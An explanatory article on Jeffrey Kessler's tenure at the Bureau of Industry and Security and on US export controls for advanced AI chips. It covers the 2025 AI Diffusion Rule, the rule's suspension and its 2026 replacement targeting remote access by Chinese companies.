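# Jeffrey Kessler and the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule

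## Kessler's office and the rule he inherited

Jeffrey Kessler is an American trade lawyer who has headed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) since March 2025. BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, and issues licences for them. Kessler inherited the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month Kessler told his enforcement staff not to enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and noted that it had never been enforced.

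Kessler joined the law firm WilmerHale in 2011, left for the first Trump administration and returned in 2021 (WilmerHale, 2025). In between he was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Enforcement and Compliance, the official who investigates foreign goods sold in the United States at unfairly low or subsidised prices. As head of BIS he deals mainly with exports, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Hon. Jeffrey Kessler* also lists among his duties investigating whether imports threaten national security. The Senate Banking Committee approved him along party lines after a hearing in February 2025, and the full Senate confirmed him by 54 votes to 45 on 13 March, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Kessler Confirmed to Lead BIS* (2025). He was still in office in early December 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed him rather than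 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a controversy over the chip designer Nvidia, as reported in Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026).

### How an export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, require an exporter to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter first checks the item against BIS's list of controlled goods, software and technology, which assigns each entry a code. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090.a, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.a. The code and destination together usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence, but the customer or the intended use can also trigger a licence requirement where the destination alone would not. For example, exports to a company on the Entity List need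 a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

When an export requires a licence, the exporter can ship without applying for one if the deal meets the conditions of a "licence exception". Otherwise the exporter must apply, and the EAR specify whether officials should lean towards approval, lean towards denial, or judge the case on its merits. The requirements still apply after the goods leave the US, so a buyer in Dubai who resells a controlled chip to someone in another country may need a licence too. They also cover many foreign-made products that depend on US technology. Without that provision, the controls would miss most of the chips they are meant to cover, because Nvidia has its chips made largely in Taiwan.

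BIS has a good deal of freedom within this system. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, exempts export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take public comment first. This allowed the Biden administration to issue a worldwide regulation in a single step. BIS can also publish guidance, choose which violations to pursue, and send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence for a named item, customer or use.

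In other matters, Kessler's office depends on other officials. He answers to the Commerce Secretary, and some powers belong specifically to the Secretary. For example, the November 2026 rule lets the Secretary add countries to a list that needs licences for advanced chips, after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The White House reviews significant regulations before they are published. Licence applications go to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which may object, and a dispute among them goes through a series of committees and can end with the President. An assistant secretary at the Bureau of Industry and Security chairs one of these committees, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, according to *Thea Kendler*, the bureau's profile of a former holder of that post.

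Additions to the Entity List also go through a committee of departments chaired by Commerce. Agreement among the other departments may not be enough to add a company quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that Treasury, State and Defense had for months favoured putting Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, on an export control list. He blamed Commerce for the failure to act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

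### What the Biden administration wanted from the rule

BIS had restricted AI chips before the AI Diffusion Rule. In October 2022 it required a licence to send the most advanced ones to China. A year later it extended the requirement to other countries of concern, and to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China) wherever they operated. The reasoning was that even a small number of chips could help a hostile military.

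The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to countries that were mostly not hostile. According to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), training the most advanced AI models takes large clusters of chips, and officials expected such models to lower the barriers to building weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Officials therefore worried that an adversary might steal from, rent or divert any large cluster abroad. Diversion, the rerouting of an item to someone who could not lawfully have received it, was already a concern. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were using subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips.

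Yet the administration did not want to stop the trade. It argued that foreign customers would find uses for AI that US firms would miss, and that US developers might themselves need data centres abroad to keep their lead. So it restricted exports according to risk. The largest clusters would stay in the United States and close allies, or go to approved operators under strict security, and other buyers could have enough chips for less advanced AI. Officials also hoped that if each new generation of models spread in stages, they would have time to study its dangers and prepare safeguards before it was available everywhere.

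### Three tiers of countries

The rule required a licence to send any 3A090.a chip to any destination. A chip falls under that code if its total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power, is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance density is also high enough. The Nvidia H100, a standard chip for AI training at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800. The requirement's practical effect depended on the country, and people commonly described the rule as having three tiers.

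The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies located there could keep buying chips without a licence if their ultimate parent was also from the first tier. They had to certify, once, that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

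Macau and the countries in Group D:5 were at the other end. The strict rules for them did not change, and officials would still presume that they should deny an application.

Everyone else was in the second tier, about 120 countries by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The tier included friendly states such as India, Israel and Switzerland. It also split the European Union by including Poland, Austria and Portugal but not Germany or Spain. Each second-tier country, regardless of size, had a cap of 790,000,000 TPP of licensed chips in total from 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume approval up to that cap and refuse anything beyond it. A government that gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100%, though no country had qualified when the rule came out.

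Dividing the cap by the score of one chip gives its size in hardware:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

That was the allowance for a whole country over three years. A country buying newer, faster chips would have reached it with fewer of them, because the rule counted computing power rather than the number of chips.

Small orders were exempt from the cap. A buyer outside Macau and Group D:5 could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The seller had to deal with the buyer directly, obtain a certificate that the buyer was within its limit and send BIS a copy. The limit applied to total shipments from all sellers to the ultimate parent company and its subsidiaries, so a buyer could not stay under it by splitting an order between suppliers or subsidiaries.

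### Authorised data-centre operators

For buyers who wanted more, the rule offered two versions of a status called "validated end user". An operator that BIS had vetted in advance could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

Companies from the first tier, in practice mainly the large US cloud providers, could apply for a "universal" authorisation, which let them build data centres anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5. They could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

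A "national" authorisation was open to companies from the second tier as well, but it covered one country at a time and had a ceiling. The ceiling rose each quarter, from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. BIS chose these numbers to keep an operator's cluster about 12 months behind the size BIS thought the most advanced models would need.

| Limit in the rule | TPP | H100s at 15,800 each |
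|---|---:|---:|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full increase for assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National operator, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| National operator, per country, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 |
| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

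By 2027, one authorised operator could have held more than six times as many chips as its whole country could obtain under ordinary licences. The operator's chips also did not count against the country's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company that first buys chips under licences, which count against the country's cap, and then becomes a national operator with its own allowance. The low country cap was partly meant to put pressure on companies. BIS wrote that it would encourage them to qualify for authorisation.

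To qualify, an operator had to meet the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, vet staff who had access to the site, and keep its servers in windowless rooms. It also had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese companies, and twice a year it had to account to BIS for the chips at each facility. A national authorisation also required the host government to have an arrangement with the US government.

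### One order, step by step

Suppose that a Polish cloud company had ordered 5,000 H100s in 2026 for a data centre in Warsaw, with the rule in force.

The seller first checks the item. The H100's TPP of 15,800 is far above the 4,800 threshold, so it is a 3A090.a chip and needs a licence for every destination. Poland is not on the list of allies, so the first-tier exemption does not apply, but it is not in Group D:5 either, so the destination raises no automatic problem. The seller then checks that the buyer has no parent company in China or another embargoed country, is not on the Entity List and does not plan a forbidden use.

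The order of 5,000 chips at 15,800 TPP each totals 79,000,000 TPP, almost three times the small-order limit, so the seller applies for a licence. The rule required the seller to attach the purchase order so that nobody could reserve part of a country's cap without a real sale. BIS consults the other departments, and if Poland still has room under its cap, they start from a presumption of approval. A licence is generally valid for one year.

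The order would have used exactly a tenth of Poland's three-year allowance. Once the cap was exhausted, officials would have refused further orders of this kind. A refused buyer would have had to win a national authorisation, wait for its government to negotiate a higher cap, or rent computing power from an authorised operator. The operator would have needed permission from BIS to let a Polish company train a model above the rule's threshold for controlled model weights.

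### The first control on model weights

Weights are the numbers inside an AI model that training adjusts, and the model produces nothing useful without them. Because they are data, a thief can take them without moving anything physical, and a stolen copy can spread without limit. BIS therefore put them under export control for the first time, creating a new code, 4E091, and requiring a licence for all destinations.

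The control applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It justified the threshold partly by arguing that a lower one would have achieved little, because the weights of models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the generation of models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

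Two exemptions narrowed the control. It excluded "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It also excluded any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download. The capability threshold would therefore have risen whenever a developer released an open model more capable than all earlier ones.

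Officials would presume denial of licence applications for the remaining weights if the company was from outside the first tier. Companies from the first tier could store these weights abroad without a licence, except in Macau and countries in Group D:5, if the facility met the security requirements. The control also covered weights that a foreign developer trained outside the United States on chips subject to the EAR. It did not cover ordinary use of a model over the internet, so a customer in Warsaw could still have used an American chatbot.

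Companies could use some of the exemptions and authorisations as soon as the rule appeared. The main obligations, including the worldwide licence requirement, applied from 15 May 2025, and operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the strictest security standards. The Senate confirmed Kessler nine weeks before the May date.

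## How the rule was set aside and then removed

The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before its main obligations would have applied. In a press release that day, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the department was rescinding the rule because it would have held back American innovation by burdening companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

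The release attributes one act to Kessler himself, an instruction to BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. In an accompanying statement, he promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, and called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". He did not explain how BIS would distinguish trusted countries from others, as the rule's three tiers had been meant to do.

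BIS planned to publish a regulation later to formalise the rescission, and a replacement rule at an unspecified date. It also issued three guidance documents on AI chips that day.

The wording of the release changed within days. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm's alert, the department had "initiated a rescission". The firm added on 16 May that BIS had published an updated release, and the version on the BIS website says "announced a rescission" instead. "Initiated" was more accurate, because the rescission was not yet complete. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, imposes other controls* (2025) also treated it as unfinished, describing an "intent to rescind" that would be followed by a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. But Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting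 US AI chip exports has been rescinded* and the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) reported that the department had already rescinded the rule.

It is unclear how much of the decision was Kessler's own. BIS credited the rescission to the Commerce Department, which Lutnick heads, and attributed only the instruction to enforcement staff to Kessler by name. Kessler made his statement on behalf of the whole administration. Engadget notes that President Trump had already dropped Biden's broader AI guidelines in his first executive orders, so Kessler, an under secretary confirmed only two months earlier, was probably not setting the direction alone.

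### What remained in the regulations

A regulation stays in force until the agency amends or repeals it. Kessler's instruction meant that BIS would not pursue violations of the rule, but it left the licence requirement in the text. He or a successor could have withdrawn the instruction without changing the regulations. After 15 May 2025, for example, the EAR still required a licence for the Warsaw order of 5,000 H100s. The seller could ship without one, in violation of the requirement, because BIS had promised not to enforce it.

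According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the worldwide requirement in the unenforced text applied to advanced chips and to computers and other products that contained them. The control on model weights also stayed in the regulations.

Setting the AI Diffusion Rule aside was complicated because it had rewritten older restrictions as well as adding new ones. It had absorbed the existing licence requirements for China and other countries of concern into the worldwide requirement and put some of BIS's earlier guidance into the regulations. Companies therefore had to work out which parts BIS was still enforcing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity on this point from May 2025 until the formal repeal.

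Chinese companies bought restricted Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, a loophole that Asia Times (2026) traces to the May 2025 announcement. BIS replied in May 2026 that such buyers had needed a licence since 2023, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) concluded that the pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. A short regulation in 2025 that repealed the worldwide licence requirement and restored the older ones would have avoided much of the confusion and its effects.

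### The arguments over the rule

Both stated reasons reflected real complaints. The Associated Press reported that the department was responding to the technology industry and to other countries. The diplomatic objection is hard to dispute, because the rule had put many friendly governments in the second tier.

The complaint about burden is only partly convincing. Companies from the allied countries and small buyers in the second tier could still order without a licence. The heavier requirements fell on large orders from outside the close allies and on cloud companies with data centres abroad, which was the business the Biden administration most wanted to supervise.

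The case for the rule began with smuggling. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, reported in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that smugglers were re-exporting Nvidia chips to China from countries that needed no licence, and that H100s were available on Chinese cloud services. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had unrestricted access to chips abroad through cloud providers.

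SemiAnalysis also counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a tenth of that capacity could power more than 200,000 H100s, over four times what the rule would have allowed Malaysia under ordinary licences. This supported the Biden administration's other argument, that the largest AI clusters should stay in the United States and close allies. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, defended the rule as "an important step forward".

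The Trump administration still treated smuggling as a problem. One of its three guidance documents of 13 May was about diversion, and Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks, thought the documents focused more narrowly on China's access. Commerce officials also said that they would place new controls on countries with a history of diverting chips to China, according to MacKenzie. That was a reasonable answer to the smuggling argument, since requiring licences for a few countries would offend far fewer governments than a worldwide system. But the department gave up the broad rule before the new country controls were ready, and those took another 18 months.

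The argument about large clusters had no equally narrow answer, because keeping them in the United States meant limiting sales to friendly countries. The two administrations also disagreed about the danger. In January 2025, BIS considered a large cluster dangerous in itself, even in a friendly country, whereas Kessler, under his "inclusive strategy", saw such a cluster mainly as a chance to spread American technology.

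### Eighteen months without a replacement

The promised replacement was vague from the start. Engadget wrote that it might become tied to tariff negotiations. In January 2026 the department published a rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which allowed case-by-case review for applicants who met extra security requirements. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) cites the rule as the basis for BIS's approval of such sales. Neither that rule nor the guidance of May 2026, which restated an existing requirement, replaced the worldwide system.

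Lutnick and Kessler may have caused part of the delay. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios article, cites six high-level sources who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. It reports that in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, while Lutnick and Kessler resisted pressure to carry it out. One source said that Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others had pressed the two men at a meeting "and they were refusing".

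On 5 November the dispute reached the Oval Office. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China, and Trump decided against him after phoning Elon Musk. Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back", according to Caputo and Curi.

These accounts are anonymous and apparently come from people on the winning side of the argument. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick that day and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The officials were arguing mainly about companies suspected of diversion, particularly Megaspeed, so even if the accounts are right, they do not show what Kessler thought of a general rule on remote access.

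### The interim final rule of November 2026

BIS filed the new 132-page rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule, so it became binding before BIS had considered public comments. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Days before the filing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

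Its main subject is remote access, the use of chips in a foreign data centre over a network. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore lawfully rent one in another country.

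The new rule adds an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what the chips will be used for, rather than redefining renting as exporting. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data centre can be in any foreign country. If it takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must obtain a licence. Officials judge applications case by case.

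Morrison Foerster and Wiley both report that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is less than half of what the 2025 rule let a second-tier buyer import each year without a licence, and far below what the most advanced training needs. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the 2025 rule began to control model weights. The threshold therefore applies to many customers who only run models or train smaller ones, which fits BIS's stated aim of covering both uses.

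An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption could matter a good deal to a company like ByteDance.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule also makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements. The objection is reasonable, given what BIS had been telling companies since 2009.

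### Five more countries and the formal repeal

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Lutnick determined that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

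Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company from Beijing. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15,800,000, so the remote-access control applies. If the operator plans to rent out only 500, or 7,900,000 TPP, that control does not apply, but the seller still needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. An American cloud company could import chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, but it would still need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to the Beijing company.

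The new rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. It restores the older licence requirements for China and other countries of concern. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the 2025 text: a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the provision that brings foreign-made chips under US control. A separate change makes it harder for some foreign chip designers, when they have chips manufactured, to show that these are not advanced AI chips.

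| | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Interim final rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Worldwide, with exemptions for allies and small orders | Countries of concern and five others |
| National cap | 50,000 H100s over three years in the second tier | None |
| Remote access | Limits on training the most advanced models for outsiders | Licence above about 760 H100s for companies from Macau or Group D:5 |
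| US cloud companies abroad | Limits on the share of computing power in other countries | Exempt from the five-country requirement |
| Model weights | Licence for the most advanced closed models | No control |

The 2025 rule limited where computing power could accumulate, while its replacement mostly limits who may use it. The new approach spares most friendly countries and directly targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but it depends on exporters and data centres finding out who their customers really are. A national cap would have limited the number of chips in a country even if a Chinese buyer had hidden behind a local company, whereas the remote-access control fails if nobody discovers the connection. BIS seems aware of this weakness, since it requires thorough checks on customers' ownership and threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that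 tolerate evasion.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", Huamani and Rugaber reported.

### Who wrote the new rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, the announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Yet the rule amends BIS's own regulations and lists two BIS officials as contacts for questions.

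The release is dated 15 November, two days after Bessent blamed Commerce for the inaction over Megaspeed. "Commerce has the pen", he said (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, called his remarks an unusually public rebuke. The statement about authorship may have simply acknowledged that Treasury had taken over the drafting, or Commerce may have used it to distance itself from a rule it had not wanted. BIS gave no explanation.

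The release does not mention Kessler, although BIS had quoted him at length when it set the old rule aside. He headed the agency that issued the replacement, but BIS described only Treasury and the National Security Council as drafters.

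## Guidance on AI chips and how it was enforced

Until the interim final rule of November 2026, BIS relied on its older chip controls and on guidance about how it interpreted them. The three guidance documents of 13 May 2025 covered the training of AI models for military use, signs of diversion, and China's own advanced chips. BIS added a fourth in May 2026, after companies asked whether they still needed a licence to sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

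### Training AI models for military use

The EAR contain "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item if the exporter knows that it will help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained how these controls apply to AI. An exporter could need a licence if it knew that a customer would use the chips to train an AI model for a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, and that the model would be used for such weapons or military intelligence.

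The policy covered more than the original sale. A data-centre operator that already had the chips could need a licence before using them for such training, because the EAR treat a change of use or user within a country as a transfer. Americans could also need a licence to support that training, even as contractors or employees.

In 2025, for example, the policy did not require an operator in Malaysia to get a licence to rent chips to a company from Beijing that was training a customer-service model. The operator could need one if it knew that the model would analyse intercepted military communications. The remote-access control of November 2026 applies whether or not the purpose is military.

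The EAR define "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out. BIS also warned companies not to "self-blind", meaning to avoid learning facts that would require them to apply for a licence. Sellers therefore had to ask about their customers' customers. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' analysis, argued that the guidance itself gave exporters knowledge that could trigger a licence requirement. That seems right about the general risk, but a seller could not learn from a general warning what a particular customer was planning.

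A company that went ahead without a required licence risked civil or criminal penalties. BIS also said that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rules. Being listed could hurt a data centre that depends on American chips more than a fine would.

### Signs of diversion

The second document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 red flags and seven checks for companies that sell advanced chips. Some red flags are plainly suspicious, such as a large order to a residential address, a buyer that shares an address with a company on the Entity List, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers.

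Other red flags would fit many honest buyers. The first is a customer that had received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began. That describes almost every data-centre company founded since then. A red flag gives the seller a reason to investigate before shipping, but does not forbid the sale.

BIS told sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owned it, and to obtain a certificate naming the end user and the intended use. The data centre should confirm in writing that it could run the servers, and BIS recommended a site visit or an independent audit. It was also a red flag if a cloud provider could not confirm that its users were not headquartered in China.

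Data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips deserved extra scrutiny. At roughly 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, and leaving out the power for cooling, that is:

10,000 kW ÷ 10 kW × 8 = 8,000 H100s

A site of that size could serve ten Chinese customers, each renting slightly more than the roughly 760 H100s at which the November 2026 rule starts to require a licence.

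BIS presented much of this as best practice, and skipping a check did not by itself violate the EAR. But if a seller's chips later turned up in China, BIS could use the skipped check to argue that the seller had deliberately avoided finding out.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

The third document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), concerned chips that compete with Nvidia's. It warned that using advanced chips from Chinese companies risked violating General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, finance or service an item knowing that an export violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it. The guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company.

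BIS reasoned that Chinese designers probably use American software and their manufacturers probably use equipment based on American technology, so the EAR probably cover such chips wherever they are made. The designer would then have needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory another to send back the finished chips. Unless BIS had granted those licences, it presumed that production had involved a violation. Anyone who used the chips knowing this would violate General Prohibition 10.

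The evidence was strong for at least two of the three chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had manufactured a key component of the 910B and 910C. A Chinese design company, Sophgo, had ordered about $500 million worth of silicon wafers, supposedly for its own products, and diverted them to Huawei, according to a letter to Kessler from the House Select Committee on China (2026). The BIS guidance contains no separate evidence about the 910D.

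Before using such a chip, a company was supposed to ask its supplier whether BIS had authorised both the transfer of the design files to the factory and the transfer of the chips back. Reed Smith advised that companies that already had Ascend chips might need to disclose them to BIS and request permission to keep using them. Penalties could include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. BIS exempted only companies that obtained a chip solely to analyse what it could do.

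All this applied worldwide, even to deals with no American participants. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, thought companies could overcome the presumption of a violation, but that it would be difficult in practice.

BIS worded the warning cautiously, saying that the chips were "likely" made in violation of US controls and that using them "risks" another violation. China still called the guidance "unilateral bullying" and urged BIS to withdraw it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). The threat was probably weakest inside China, where BIS has little power to investigate and many users could not buy the best American chips anyway. A data centre in Malaysia that wanted to keep buying from Nvidia would have had more to lose by installing Huawei's chips.

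### What guidance can and cannot do

None of these documents changed the EAR. BIS can use guidance to explain how it reads a regulation, tell companies what checks it expects and warn them about particular products. But it must show a violation of the regulations to punish a company, and it cannot create a new licence requirement through guidance. For example, BIS needed the regulation of November 2026 to require licences for large rentals to Chinese companies with no known military purpose.

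In practice, the difference between guidance and regulation can be small. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats the May 2025 documents as new standards for what companies should know and check, although they are not regulations. A large chip supplier has good reason to follow them, since a dispute with BIS could cost more than the extra checks.

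Agencies often choose guidance because regulations take longer. BIS had less need to do this than most agencies because it can issue regulations without the usual public comment. Guidance is also a poor way to deal with a regulation that an agency has stopped enforcing, as BIS found in 2026.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the buyer itself is located. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as a Chinese buyer.

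This requirement took effect on 17 November 2023 as a separate control on such buyers. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part that covered the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement. After Kessler's May 2025 instruction, companies had to guess whether he had suspended everything in the rule or only what it had added. BIS said in 2026 that the suspension had never covered sales to these buyers.

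An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" apparently prompted BIS to act. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the memo began circulating in Washington on 29 May and alleged that Chinese companies now had unrestricted access to the most advanced chips. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials were arguing about whether their policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, to Chinese-linked buyers in Malaysia and Singapore. BIS denied that there had been a gap and said it had enforced the requirement continuously since 2023.

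The May 2025 documents partly support BIS. In its diversion guidance, BIS told sellers to find out where a customer's ultimate parent was headquartered and counted a refusal to answer as a red flag. Steptoe wrote at the time that setting the AI Diffusion Rule aside did not affect the older chip controls.

But in the same guidance BIS told sellers to warn customers that chips would need a licence for certain destinations, and did not mention a licence for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Reed Smith described Kessler's instruction simply as not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which by then contained the older requirement. BIS was probably right about the law, since the requirement had remained in the regulations throughout. Still, a company could have misunderstood in good faith, and BIS took a year to correct the misunderstanding.

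BIS made a concession to data centres that had bought chips during that year. Under General Prohibition 10, an operator that knew its chips had arrived without a required licence would normally have to stop using them. BIS said that the new guidance did not require bona fide operators to stop "until further notice". The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that this covers data centres that may have received unlicensed chips. BIS gave exporters no similar assurance and referred companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

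The number of chips involved is unknown. Tom's Hardware repeats an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" that one source gave to the South China Morning Post, but the estimate refers to chips in the article's headline and to servers in its text. At eight chips per server, the version in the text would mean eight times as many chips.

On 6 August 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, thanked Kessler for clarifying the rule on subsidiaries and raised a second problem with the same cause. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, also issued in January 2025, required chip manufacturers to presume that chips made with relatively advanced processes were restricted AI chips unless an exception applied. BIS wrote it to prevent a repeat of the Sophgo case, in which a customer had apparently misled TSMC about what TSMC was making and for whom. The rule relied on the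 worldwide licence requirement first introduced in the AI Diffusion Rule, so a manufacturer might conclude that BIS had suspended these checks as well.

As far as Moolenaar knew, TSMC and other manufacturers had continued to comply. He still wanted BIS either to issue guidance like that of 31 May, or to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and restore a separate licence requirement for manufacturers. He also asked for a staff briefing by the end of August on BIS's plans and any resulting diversion. The letter is not evidence that subsidiaries had bought chips lawfully. But Moolenaar supported setting the rule aside, so his complaint that the announcement "created ambiguity" is harder to dismiss as partisan.

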